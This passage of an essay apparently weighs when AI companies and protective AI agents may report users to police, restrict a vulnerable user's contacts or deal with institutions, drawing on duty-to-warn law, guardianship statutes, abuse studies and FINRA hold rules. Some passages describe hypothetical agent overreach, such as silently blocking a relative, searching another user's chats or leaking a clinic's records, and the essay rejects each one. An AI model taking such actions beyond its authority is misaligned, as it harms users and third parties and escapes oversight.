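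Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. After rehearing the case in 1976, the court replaced this with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock et al., 2006) stresses that a warning is only one way to meet the later duty. Therapists can choose the measure that fits, such as more frequent sessions, a hospital stay or a call to the police. Even so, lawyers and judges went on calling it a duty to warn, and two appeal rulings in 2004 treated therapists as liable for not warning, whatever their reasons.

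Herbert and Young (2002), in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, point out that Poddar's clinicians had already notified the police and tried to have him committed. A referral would therefore not necessarily have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The people who receive a report must also know how to respond to it. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1998–1999 survey of police in Michigan and North Carolina, in which 45 per cent of stations had received at least one warning from a therapist but only 3 per cent of officers knew of the Tarasoff ruling.

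By one count, 33 US states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 11 allow them to break confidentiality but don't require it, and 6 offer no guidance. In most states with a duty, it applies only when there is an identifiable victim and an imminent threat. Scenarios of gun violence with no named target would probably not have met that test, so OpenAI's old threshold was close to the one many therapists work under. Its new criteria can lead to a report on weaker evidence.

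A legal duty can also lead people who misunderstand it to overreport. In another survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. Some 41 per cent wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the risk was uncertain. Courts rarely hold therapists liable. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier and colleagues, 2010) examined 70 appeal cases from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts for the people suing.

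### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Some patients will hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment if they know that a therapist may report them. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) tested whether this effect outweighs the benefit of warnings, and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raise a state's homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent.

States adopted their laws in different years, which makes it possible to compare each state before and after with the changes in other states over the same period. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the study, sets out the model for 1981 to 2003:

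ln *H*ᵢₜ = *αm*ᵢₜ + *βd*ᵢₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *s*ᵢ + *y*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

*H* is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in state *i* and year *t*. The variable *m* equals 1 if the state requires warnings, and *d* equals 1 if it only permits them. *X* covers other influences, such as unemployment, income, police spending and drug use. Lasting differences between states are represented by *s*, national changes from year to year by *y*, and the unexplained remainder by *e*. An *α* of 0.05 means roughly 5 per cent more homicides after a law requiring warnings.

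Edwards also checked whether the laws seemed to affect crimes that therapists' warnings should not influence, such as car theft and robbery. The laws showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that the model's result reflects a general rise in crime when states passed them.

The result still deserves caution. Edwards (2010) put the effect at 8.9 per cent in an earlier working paper, *Doing Their Duty*, so the estimate is sensitive to how the analysis is done. Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33, while one review counted 27. Crack cocaine drove up killings in many cities during the same years, and Edwards had to combine two imperfect measures of its use. The method can also give misleading results when states adopt laws at different times and the effects grow or fade.

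The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by that group would have to rise by about half to increase all homicides by 5 per cent. Some of the additional killers might be outside that group because they had avoided treatment, but the rise would still be a large response to a change in therapists' duties. The data also don't show patients avoiding treatment. The direct evidence comes from surveys in which therapists said their patients had become more guarded, and Edwards acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate.

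The study is therefore weak evidence that warnings cause more deaths overall, but it gives good reason not to assume that more reporting makes people safer. Users can leave a chatbot more easily than a therapist. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar a series of safety responses in late 2025. She wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This is one case, described by a company defending itself, but it shows how a stricter system can lose the chance to monitor the person who raises the most concern.

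### What the law requires of AI companies

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may produce the first important ruling on whether a chatbot company has a duty like a therapist's. Victims, their families and the province accuse OpenAI of failures that contributed to the shooting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that in a motion made public on 7 December, OpenAI argues it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's claim that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

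OpenAI's position has considerable merit. A therapist has clinical training and gets to know a patient over time, while a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot assess each of them. This argument is weaker once employees have read a particular user's messages and discussed calling the police, as they had with Van Rootselaar, because by then the company knew more about her than it could know about most users.

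A separate ruling shows how little control users have over their chats once a case reaches court. Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, some to protect living people. OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits what companies may disclose about users' messages.

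That act allows a company to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Van Dort notes that neither this act nor any other US law requires companies to report credible threats of violence, and that Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content suggesting a serious threat to life or safety.

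Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

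Lawmakers who also want to make companies liable for missed suicides should consider the evidence on psychiatrists. In *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018) found signs that making psychiatrists more liable for patients' suicides may have an adverse effect. A chatbot company facing such liability might close distressed users' accounts or refuse to talk about suicide, leaving those users with less help.

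### When to involve the police

Planned attacks are far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so a detector for planned attacks raises many more false alarms for each true one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 users in a million are planning serious violence, and that the detector and reviewers are as accurate as in the suicide example. For every million users, they would pass on about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of police referrals would be right. For half the referrals to be right, the system would have to refer fewer than one harmless user in 100,000.

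Specific evidence, such as a named target, a weapon and a date, would make a referral much more likely to be correct. This is the best argument for OpenAI's old threshold, but a dangerous user may never mention these details to a chatbot. Reviewers can also look for signs such as a history of violence or the ability to carry out an attack. Johnson and colleagues recommend that therapists distinguish patients who make a threat from those who pose one.

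Van Dort proposes an intermediate step based on the US system for child abuse material, in which companies report to a national clearing house that passes reports on to the police. For threats of violence, companies would report to a tip line, and independent experts would decide whether to inform the police. The experts would usually stop a mistaken report before it led to a police visit to the user's home.

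The expert might still read the user's private messages. The child-protection law lets a company include the complete communication in its report, which is much more than a Trusted Contact receives. The law requires companies to report the material they find, but not to search for it. A similar rule for violence would limit surveillance, but it could also give companies a reason not to look.

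## Restricting the people around the protected person

An alert informs someone, who can then decide what to do. Blocking the nephew's calls restricts him directly, although he isn't the agent's user and hasn't agreed to anything. He may never find out why his aunt stopped answering. Guardians also sometimes have to restrict other people, and the limits on what they may do depend on whose power they are using.

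### A guardian's power over other people

A guardian takes over decisions that the adult would otherwise make, so a guardian can normally do to other people only what the adult could do. Ruth can leave a phone call unanswered, ask a visitor to leave her house or sue someone who owes her money, and a guardian with the right authority can do these things for her. Ruth cannot go through her nephew's bank statements or order him to stay out of the park, so her guardian cannot do so either.

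Let *R* be the set of things Ruth may lawfully do to other people, and *D* the set of powers that she or a court has handed over. The protector's power over others, *G*, must fall within both:

*G* ⊆ *R* ∩ *D*

Anything outside *R* needs public authority, such as a court order.

English law draws this line for deputies, whom courts appoint to make decisions for people who lack capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s17* lists the court's powers, which include deciding what contact the person will have with others and prohibiting a named person from having contact with them. Section 20 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not let a court give a deputy the power to prohibit contact. A deputy might decide that Ruth will see her nephew on Sundays, but only a judge can order him to stay away. Deputies also have no power over a decision that the person can make at the time. If Ruth's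 capacity comes and goes, and she understands the risk when she invites her nephew to lunch, the deputy cannot overrule her.

New Mexico's law has moved in a similar direction. The 2018 version, in Justia's *General powers and duties of the limited guardian and guardian* (2018), gave a guardian the same powers over the adult that a parent has over a minor child. A parent can forbid a child to see a friend simply out of disapproval. The newer text, which Counsel Stack publishes, omits the grant of parental powers. This may change little in practice, because the 2018 version already limited a guardian's control over visitors. Both versions let some guardians go to court to make a person who owes the adult support pay it. The adult would have had the same remedy, and it still requires a judge.

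A guardian who holds one of Ruth's powers has less freedom in using it than she would. Ruth may refuse her nephew's calls because his voice annoys her, but a guardian needs a reason connected with her welfare, because the guardian's refusal also takes something away from Ruth. The nephew has no general right to make her answer, which helps to explain why American contact laws mostly protect the adult's freedom to communicate and do much less for the other person.

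### Call screening, visitors and secret monitoring

Call screening is mostly within Ruth's own powers. She could answer every call and hang up on strangers, so she can tell an agent to do it for her. She could not have her nephew's number disconnected, so the agent can't do that for her either.

Screening stops being Ruth's choice when she doesn't know about it. If the agent sends the nephew's calls to voicemail and never mentions them, the agent, not Ruth, has refused to talk to him. If the agent read her a list of the blocked calls each evening, she could call him back.

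An agent that controls a smart lock can leave the door closed when Ruth doesn't want a visitor. But if the nephew lives with her, he may have a right to be there, for example as a tenant. Ruth could not end that right by changing the lock, so the agent could not end it by refusing to open the door.

Ruth has little power to monitor the nephew secretly. She may reread the messages he sent her, check her own statements for payments to him and write down what he said on the phone. She may not read his email or track his phone, even if she strongly suspects him. Whether she may record his calls to her depends on the state, because some US states require everyone on a call to consent and others require only one person's consent. An agent can avoid most of this problem by telling callers that it is recording.

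Suppose the nephew uses an agent from the same company as Ruth's. The company could search his conversations for signs that he plans to take her money, and might well find something useful. But Ruth could never search them herself, so doing so is outside the mandate of an agent acting for her.

But the principle leaves a gap. Ruth could look up every court case, property sale and public post that mentions her nephew, but it would take weeks and she would probably never try. An agent can do it in minutes for everyone who writes to her. Each search may be lawful, but together they would produce a file on all of her friends. The effort required used to limit this kind of snooping, so an agent's mandate now has to limit it instead, for example by allowing such searches only when someone asks Ruth for a large sum.

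### Three states' rules on restricting contact

In Maine, New Mexico and Washington, an adult under guardianship may communicate with other people by default. A court in each state can restrict contact, and a guardian with good cause can restrict it before a court does. The rules are in the Maine Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power*, the New Mexico text from Counsel Stack and the Washington State Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power*.

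| | Maine | New Mexico | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause to believe | Contact with the person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm | Contact with a specified person poses the same kind of risk | There is an immediate need to prevent abuse, neglect, abandonment, financial exploitation or unnecessary significant distress |
| Time limit | None stated | Seven business days for family and existing social contacts, sixty days for others | Fourteen days to file a petition, then until the court decides |
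| Who has to go to court | Whoever objects to the restriction | A guardian who wants a longer restriction | The guardian |

A Maine guardian must tell the adult about the restriction immediately, orally and in writing, and send written notice within seven days to everyone else entitled to notice. The notice describes the restriction, gives the court's contact details and explains the right to object. This works well for an adult who can read the notice and call the court. If Ruth puts the notice in a drawer and forgets it, the restriction can continue indefinitely unless someone else objects.

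New Mexico's time limits apply even if nobody objects to the restriction. Relatives commit much of the abuse of older people, but the shorter limit for them makes sense because wrongly cutting someone off from a grandson for two months does far more damage than wrongly cutting them off from a telephone salesman. A fraudster who has spent months befriending Ruth online might count as an existing social contact, so the distinction will sometimes favour the wrong person. The provision also has no rule on whether a guardian may impose a second seven-day restriction when the first ends.

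Washington law requires a guardian who restricts an adult's contact with others to justify the restriction to a judge. The judge must write down the facts behind a protection order, and the order may be no more restrictive than necessary. A judge may deny contact altogether only after finding that reasonable limits on its time, place or manner are unlikely to protect the adult. However, a guardian's temporary restriction stays in force until the court decides, so it can last a long time if the court is slow.

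An AI agent could make total bans harder to justify under a rule like Washington's, because it could enforce narrower limits that a judge might otherwise have thought impractical. For example, it could put the nephew's calls through only in the afternoon, or invite Ruth's friend to join them. But a supervised call isn't private for Ruth or the nephew, and a judge comparing these limits with a ban should weigh that loss too.

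If Ruth had a guardian in Maine, her nephew might not have a clear right to object to the guardian's restrictions. A 2021 chart of state laws by Evangeline Stewart, then graduating from Stetson College of Law, lists the adult's spouse, domestic partner and adult children as those who may object there. In Minnesota the restricted person can ask the court to change or remove the restriction, and in Oregon any interested person can challenge it. In Rhode Island a guardian needs a court order to restrict visits, and the courts can penalise a guardian who deliberately isolates an adult.

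Some adults can no longer say whom they want to see. In Tennessee and Utah, according to Stewart, a past relationship can be grounds for presuming that such an adult consents to a visit. Washington requires the guardian to explain the decision in plain language, involve the adult as much as possible and give substantial weight to their present and past preferences. An agent that treated Ruth's silence as a reason to keep her nephew away would instead be presuming that she refuses the visit.

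### Court orders against a named person

A guardian's restriction controls access to the adult. It doesn't prohibit the other person from waiting outside the house, so someone who needs that protection has to ask a court for it.

The Maine Legislature's *Basis for protective arrangements instead of guardianship for adult* lets a judge restrict access by a person who puts the adult at serious risk of physical or psychological harm, or require that person's visits to be supervised. The provision on access doesn't mention financial harm, although a general clause lets judges make other limited arrangements. A Maine guardian, however, can restrict contact because of a financial risk. Washington's version, in Justia's *Basis for protective arrangement instead of guardianship for adult* (2023), includes financial harm and refers to "a specified person".

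In both states the adult must also have the kind of unmet need and inability that a guardianship requires, so Ruth would probably not qualify even if her nephew were bullying her for money.

Under Scotland's *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007*, a sheriff (a judge) can make a banning order, which keeps someone out of a place if they are seriously harming an adult at risk or are likely to. The sheriff must also be satisfied that the ban would safeguard the adult's well-being or property better than moving the adult would. This comparison matters because moving the victim can seem gentler when it means nobody has to confront the abuser. A woman who leaves her son in the house and moves into a care home to escape him loses her kitchen, her neighbours and perhaps her cat.

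The adult or another person entitled to live in the home can apply for a banning order, and in some circumstances so can the local council. The council must apply if the criteria are met, nobody else is likely to apply and no other case to remove the person who would be banned is pending. The order lasts no more than six months, even if it is varied. The sheriff may allow supervised visits or visits at set times, and may attach a power of arrest.

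The person under the ban also has rights. The Scottish Government's *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007: Code of Practice* explains that the applicant must normally notify them, that they can appeal, and that they can ask the sheriff to change or end the order if circumstances change. The sheriff can waive notice to protect the adult from serious harm. If the person under the ban has a right to live in the home and the adult doesn't, the sheriff cannot ban that person from it. An order can require someone to look after belongings they leave behind, such as pets or computers. The code advises applicants to seek the shortest period possible, though they may apply for a new order when one expires.

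Coercion is difficult to address when nobody lacks capacity. UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court’s “great safety net”* (2012) describes the case of DL, a man in his fifties who lived with his 90-year-old mother and 85-year-old father. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), the courts assumed for the purposes of the case that he had been physically and verbally aggressive towards his parents and had controlled their contact with others, including care professionals. He also allegedly tried to make his father sign over the house and pressed both parents to agree to a care home for his mother, against her wishes. DL disputed most of these allegations.

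The Court of Protection, which handles cases under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, could not help because both parents had capacity. Garden Court Chambers' *2012 03 Incapacity* (2012) explains that the local authority instead asked the High Court for an injunction restraining the son's behaviour. The authority relied on the court's inherent jurisdiction, meaning powers that do not come from statute. In March 2012 the Court of Appeal confirmed that these powers can still protect vulnerable adults who have capacity.

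Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) quotes an earlier ruling on the people such powers can cover. These include adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to make a free choice or give genuine consent. The court needs only a reasonable belief that an adult is in this position.

An injunction against the son has a clear advantage over a guardian for the parents because it leaves the decisions about the house and the care home with them and tries to stop him pressuring them. But the parents may not want it. They may love their son, depend on him for shopping and would rather put up with his temper than live alone. A judge who overrules them can end up deciding how two capable adults should live. Legal scholars have also complained that it is unclear when the courts should use this power, what they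 should do with it and how they should decide.

This is harder still for a company. A judge can hear from the parents separately, give the son a chance to reply, and answer to an appeal court. An AI system that infers coercion from messages has none of these safeguards, so it should offer the user help or suggest that someone with authority investigate, rather than act as if a court had granted an injunction.

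### When action against an abuser harms the victim

In 1987 and 1988, police in Milwaukee took part in an experiment on minor domestic assaults. When officers had grounds for an arrest, they opened a sealed envelope containing a randomly assigned instruction either to arrest the suspect or only to warn them. Two thirds of suspects were assigned to arrest. Officers followed the instruction in 98 per cent of cases, and the suspects they arrested usually went home within hours.

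Researchers searched death records for the 1,125 victims 23 years later. Time reported that 91 had died, 70 in the arrest group and 21 in the warning group. The death rate was 64 per cent higher after an arrest, at about 93 per 1,000 victims compared with 57 after a warning. Retaliatory killing does not explain the difference, because only three of the deaths were murders and the two groups had the same murder rate. Heart disease and other illnesses caused most of the deaths. The increase was 98 per cent among African-American victims and 9 per cent among white victims.

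Random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss, but it is much less certain than it looks from the headline figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2 per cent to a 163 per cent increase in deaths. The researchers had not predicted the result, and the racial difference came from one of 22 subgroup comparisons. Their proposed explanation, lasting stress from seeing a partner arrested, is a guess, because nobody had interviewed the victims since the first six months. The two groups also differed somewhat at the start, for example in how many suspects had jobs, though adjusting for this made the gap in deaths larger.

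*Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026), a much larger English study, suggests the opposite. It examined more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands. Call handlers assigned officers to cases almost at random, and some officers were more likely than others to make an arrest, so comparing the officers let the researchers estimate the effect of arrest itself. An arrest reduced further domestic violence calls over the next year by 51 per cent. In an earlier version, Amaral and colleagues (2023) found that arrest nearly eliminated a large rise in repeat abuse in the first 48 hours, and recommended that police arrest more readily.

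Both results could be right, because repeat calls in one year and deaths over 23 years are different outcomes. An arrest might prevent the next assault while adding to a victim's long-term stress. Arrest in the West Midlands also made a criminal charge more likely, whereas prosecutors took up few of the Milwaukee cases. A protector can't assume that an intervention has helped just because it removed the abuser for the night.

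Ruth's situation is closer to the one studied in *Results from an Elder Abuse Prevention Experiment in New York City* (Davis and Medina-Ariza, 2001). The experiment took place in 60 public housing projects, and a random half received posters, leaflets and talks about elder abuse. Over the next ten months, 403 residents of the 60 projects reported elder abuse to the police. A police officer and a domestic violence counsellor visited half of these households, chosen by lottery, and explained the victim's legal options and the services available.

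Households that had the visit and lived in a project with the education campaign reported more physical abuse than the others, both six and twelve months later, though the researchers had expected less abuse. They also called the police more often in the first six months. Visits without the campaign led to more calls but not to more reported abuse.

Davis and Medina-Ariza thought the most plausible of three explanations was that the combined programme had provoked the abusers. Another was that victims had become more sensitive to abuse, but then reports of psychological abuse should have risen most, and they didn't. The third was that victims had become more willing to report abuse, but they expressed no greater confidence in the police. Two thirds of the abusers were children or grandchildren of the victim, and an older person who depends on a son has fewer ways to leave than someone with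 a violent partner.

It is hard to see how the programme could have provoked them, though. Only half the targeted households received the full visit, on average 56 days after the call to the police, and most visits took less than 20 minutes. The abuser was present at fewer than 5 per cent of them. Only 6 per cent of older residents attended the talks, and victims in those projects knew no more about elder abuse or the available services than anyone else. The researchers interviewed no abusers. A later review of similar programmes, *Effects of Second Responder Programs on Repeat Incidents of Family Abuse* (2008), found no effect on the repeat abuse that victims reported. The New York result is therefore better treated as a warning that visits may backfire than as an estimate of how often they do.

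Surveys of people whose abuse someone else reported are also divided. *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar, 2025) summarises a survey of 2,462 users of an American domestic violence hotline. About 8 per cent had experienced a mandatory report, and 63 per cent of those said it had made their situation worse. The 63 per cent figure comes from 168 people, according to a published correction to the article on the survey. Of the whole sample, 35 per cent had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report.

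In their own Norwegian study, Vølstad and colleagues questioned 39 victims who had experienced a report, and 64 per cent said they were better off overall. In an earlier Kentucky study of 24 people, 75 per cent said the same. How researchers found participants probably explains part of the difference between these results and those of the hotline survey. The hotline survey reached people while they were waiting to ask for help, so it would tend to miss anyone whose problem a report had solved. Most of the Norwegian participants came from shelters, and nearly all had already left the violent relationship.

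Consent may also matter. Of the 39 Norwegian victims, 33 had agreed to at least one of the reports about them. Sixty-nine per cent said the recipient had followed up the report thoroughly. A study this small cannot separate the effects of consent and follow-up, but an agent can easily ask Ruth before it acts and check whether anyone is available to help her afterwards.

### Conditions for an AI

An agent that suspects someone of exploiting its user needs a stricter test for a restriction than for an alert, because losing contact can harm the user even when the suspicion is right. Let *p* again be the chance of being right and *B* the harm prevented if so. Let *H* be the harm the restriction would still do to the user, including retaliation and lost company, and *L* the loss to everyone if the suspicion is wrong. The restriction is worthwhile on average if:

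*p*(*B* − *H*) > (1 − *p*)*L*

When *B* is greater than *H*, this means *p* must exceed *L* / (*B* − *H* + *L*). With invented values of 10 for *B*, 4 for *H* and 3 for *L*, the threshold is 33 per cent. Ignoring the harm to the victim would lower it to 23 per cent. The imagined exploitation alert for a million users is right 32 per cent of the time, so acting on that alert alone would be justified only if the harm to the victim were ignored. If *H* is as large as *B*, even certainty doesn't justify the restriction.

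An average benefit isn't sufficient either, because it could justify sacrificing an innocent relative's interests whenever the expected savings were large enough. The agent should therefore restrict someone only if there is also a serious and specific risk, which means it can name the person, the harm and the evidence. The fact that relatives in some families exploit people with dementia is not evidence that a particular nephew will.

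When the other person isn't there, the agent should ask the user in plain language what they want. A capable user who wants the contact should have it. If the user seems frightened, the agent can help them reach someone they trust or a protective-services agency.

The restriction should match the way the harm happens. Harm done through payments calls for a limit on payments, while repeated threatening calls at midnight might only require silencing the phone at night. If the user wants no further contact with the person responsible, blocking them is the user's decision, and the agent carries it out.

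Anyone who loses contact with the user should normally be told at once, and given the date the restriction ends and the name of a person they can ask about it. The notice doesn't need to include the evidence or an accusation. But giving notice can endanger the user, because an abuser may respond by coming to the user's home. Scottish sheriffs can waive notice for this reason, and an agent should likewise refer that decision to a person with the authority to make it. In a dangerous case, the first step may be to make sure the user isn't alone.

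An agent's restriction should also end sooner than a guardian's, because no court has examined the agent or its user. New Mexico lets a guardian restrict a relative for seven business days. Three days would usually be enough for an agent to reach someone who can renew the restriction, and it should lapse if nobody does. A human reviewer at the company could lift a mistaken restriction at any time, but only the user or someone with legal authority over contact should be able to extend one. If the company could extend restrictions itself, it would have a power that English law denies even to a deputy.

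### Blocking Ruth's nephew

Suppose Ruth has no guardian and has told her agent to hold any transfer above $500 for a day. Over two weeks, her nephew asks for $900 three times. He also writes that he will stop visiting if she tells her niece about the requests. The payments would total $2,700, more than the $2,000 a year Ruth said she could afford to lose to family.

The threat and the amounts make the risk specific, and losing that much would be serious for her. The next morning, when the nephew isn't there, the agent asks Ruth how she feels about the payments. She says she is afraid he will stop coming, and that she likes it when he calls. If the agent blocked his calls, it would cause the loss he is threatening her with. The agent should hold the payments as she instructed and let his calls through. It can offer to call her old friend, who could sit with her while she decides, and give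 her the number of the local protective-services agency.

If the nephew threatens to hurt Ruth, the agent needs authority to block him. She could have given it in advance, for example by asking the agent to send calls from anyone who threatens her to voicemail until her friend has spoken to her. If she didn't, the agent can ask her now. If she can't answer and the danger is immediate, it should call the emergency services, which have the authority to act without her permission.

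Suppose Ruth has lost the capacity to decide about contact, and her niece, as guardian, blocks the nephew on a Monday. In Maine, the niece must tell Ruth that day and send the written notices within a week, and the block can then continue unless somebody objects. In New Mexico, the block ends around the middle of the following week unless she obtains a court order or arranges a milder limit. In Washington, she has two weeks to file a petition. If she uses Ruth's agent to block him, the agent should have these dates and stop blocking him when her authority to do so ends.

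The nephew may be innocent. Perhaps he had been paying for repairs to Ruth's roof, and the three requests were for money he had already spent. He may have asked her not to tell the niece because he had lost his job and was ashamed, and he may have had a bad day when he wrote the line about visiting. The agent would have seen the same messages. If it silently blocked him, he would think his aunt was ill or angry, Ruth would think he had given up on her, and she might die before either of them learned the truth.

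If the agent notified him, he could send the roofer's receipts that afternoon. He owes the agent no explanation, and refusing to send them isn't proof of guilt, since plenty of honest people would resent the request. If the receipts settle the matter, the agent should deliver any messages it withheld and release the payments if Ruth still wants to make them. It should mark the suspicion as mistaken in its records, so that his next request isn't counted as a fourth suspicious one. It should also tell everyone who heard about the suspicion, starting with the niece, that it was wrong.

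## Dealing with banks, hospitals and other institutions

Ruth's nephew can only ask her for money, but a bank can refuse to release her money, and a clinic can refuse to see her. Her agent can deal with institutions in three ways. It can speak for her, for example by complaining about a bill or appealing a refusal. It can ask an institution to use its own protective powers, for instance by asking a stockbroker to hold a suspicious withdrawal. Or it can act against an institution without permission, for example by sending a clinic's records to a newspaper.

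The agent needs only Ruth's permission to speak for her, because she could make the same call herself. Asking for a hold is more delicate, because the institution may then restrict Ruth. If the agent acts without permission, it exceeds its authority.

### Asking, complaining and appealing

With Ruth's permission, her agent can ask the clinic why it moved her appointment, dispute a charge or file an appeal before the deadline. The agent should say that it is an AI system and show what she has authorised, because the clinic has to keep her records from strangers. If the clinic offers to halve a disputed bill, Ruth decides whether to accept.

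Dealing with institutions is some of the most useful work a protective AI can do. People who are ill or confused give up on appeals because the forms are long, and an agent can fill in the forms without taking a decision away from anyone.

### Why guardians go to courts and regulators

A guardian cannot overrule an institution's refusal, because the adult could not have done so either. The UK Supreme Court applied this limit in *N v A Clinical Commissioning Group* (2017). The parents of a severely disabled young man wanted him to visit them at home, but the health body that funded his care would not pay for the extra carers he needed. The judges held that the Court of Protection could choose only among the options available to the man himself, so it could not make the health body offer another one, even if that would be in his best interests. Anyone who thought the refusal unlawful would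 have to challenge it in a different court, under the rules that govern public bodies.

A guardian knows one side of such a dispute and owes loyalty to one person, while the hospital must also care for other patients. A judge can hear both sides and order the hospital to produce documents that the guardian has no right to take. A regulator can correct a practice that harms many patients at once. If guardians could take records or beds on their own authority, nobody would first check whether they were right.

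Going to court is slow, and a sick person may not have time to wait. An AI can shorten the wait by assembling the documents and drafting the application within hours. It should not decide the dispute, because it represents one of the parties.

### How brokers hold suspicious payments

Some institutions can restrict a customer's transactions to protect the customer. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has detailed rules for this. FINRA is a non-profit that regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rules cover brokerage accounts, so suppose Ruth keeps $90,000 in one.

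FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account, and to explain in writing how it may use that contact. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), a firm can turn to the contact when it can't reach the customer, worries about the customer's health or suspects exploitation. The contact gets no authority over the account. In a 2024 survey, 42 per cent of investors said they had named one, and 81 per cent of those who hadn't did not recall being asked. Ruth's agent could help a good deal just by reminding her to name someone.

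FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, has tried to or will. The customer must be at least 65, or a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. Ruth qualifies by age, so the firm can hold her money without anyone assessing her capacity. Exploitation includes misusing a power of attorney or guardianship, so the firm can also hold a withdrawal that her guardian requests.

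Within two business days, the firm must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to trade on the account about the hold and the reason for it. It may leave out anyone who is unavailable or whom it reasonably suspects of taking part. It must also start an internal review immediately. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place, extend or end a hold, and the firm must keep records of the evidence and the decision.

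| Stage | What the firm needs | Longest total hold |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hold | A reasonable belief that exploitation is involved | 15 business days (3 weeks) |
| First extension | An internal review that supports the belief | 25 business days (5 weeks) |
| Second extension | A report to a state regulator, state agency or court | 55 business days (11 weeks) |
| Three further extensions, proposed in 2026 | Efforts to follow up with the authority, no response, and a continuing belief | 145 business days (29 weeks) |

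A regulator, agency or court can end a hold early or extend it. FINRA's guidance lets a firm restrict a whole account only if legitimate payments, such as regular bills, still go through.

### The 2026 proposals and the dispute over them

FINRA sent the proposal for a longer limit to the SEC on 13 August 2026. In a 2020 survey of firms, about 53 per cent said they had been unable to resolve a matter involving withdrawals within 25 business days. Firms also reported that some agencies had not finished investigating when the 55 days ran out, or had not replied to requests for updates. Under the proposal, a firm could extend a hold if an agency did not reply, and Ruth might wait more than six months for her own money without hearing what any outside authority thought of the evidence.

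The same filing includes a "speed bump", a delay of up to 10 business days for any adult customer the firm reasonably believes is a target of fraud. FINRA had suggested five days in January. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate and reach the customer. Staff would use the delay to talk to the customer away from the fraudster and explain how the scam works. This could help people guardianship law leaves out, such as a capable 50-year-old who believes a fraudster's story.

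The filing was still awaiting a decision on 12 October, according to FINRA's regulatory agenda, and the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists no decision on it from 15 October to 23 November. Congress has also moved to give mutual funds a similar power. The Senate passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on 18 November (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*). Funds that opt in could hold a payment for 15 business days, and for 10 more if they confirm exploitation. The bill then went to the president for signature.

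Critics disagree about whether brokers have too much power or too little responsibility. Fitapelli argued in a comment to FINRA that the current rule lets firms ignore credible warnings, and that its "may" should become "shall". PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, also asked for a more explicit duty to act. But in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, Yon (2026), an individual investor, feared "unjustified interference" in the name of protection. The head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, warned against "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong.

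A strict duty to hold payments would probably make firms stop harmless ones more often, because they could be held responsible for every theft they missed. A duty to investigate credible warnings and record the reason for any refusal to act would answer much of Fitapelli's complaint without that effect. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, requested guidance on "reasonable belief", which would also help.

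Notifying a trusted contact can do harm too. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, objected to requiring notification under the speed bump when the firm has found no sign that the customer is vulnerable. A capable customer may not want her brother to learn that she nearly sent $20,000 to a man she met online.

### When an agent should ask for a hold

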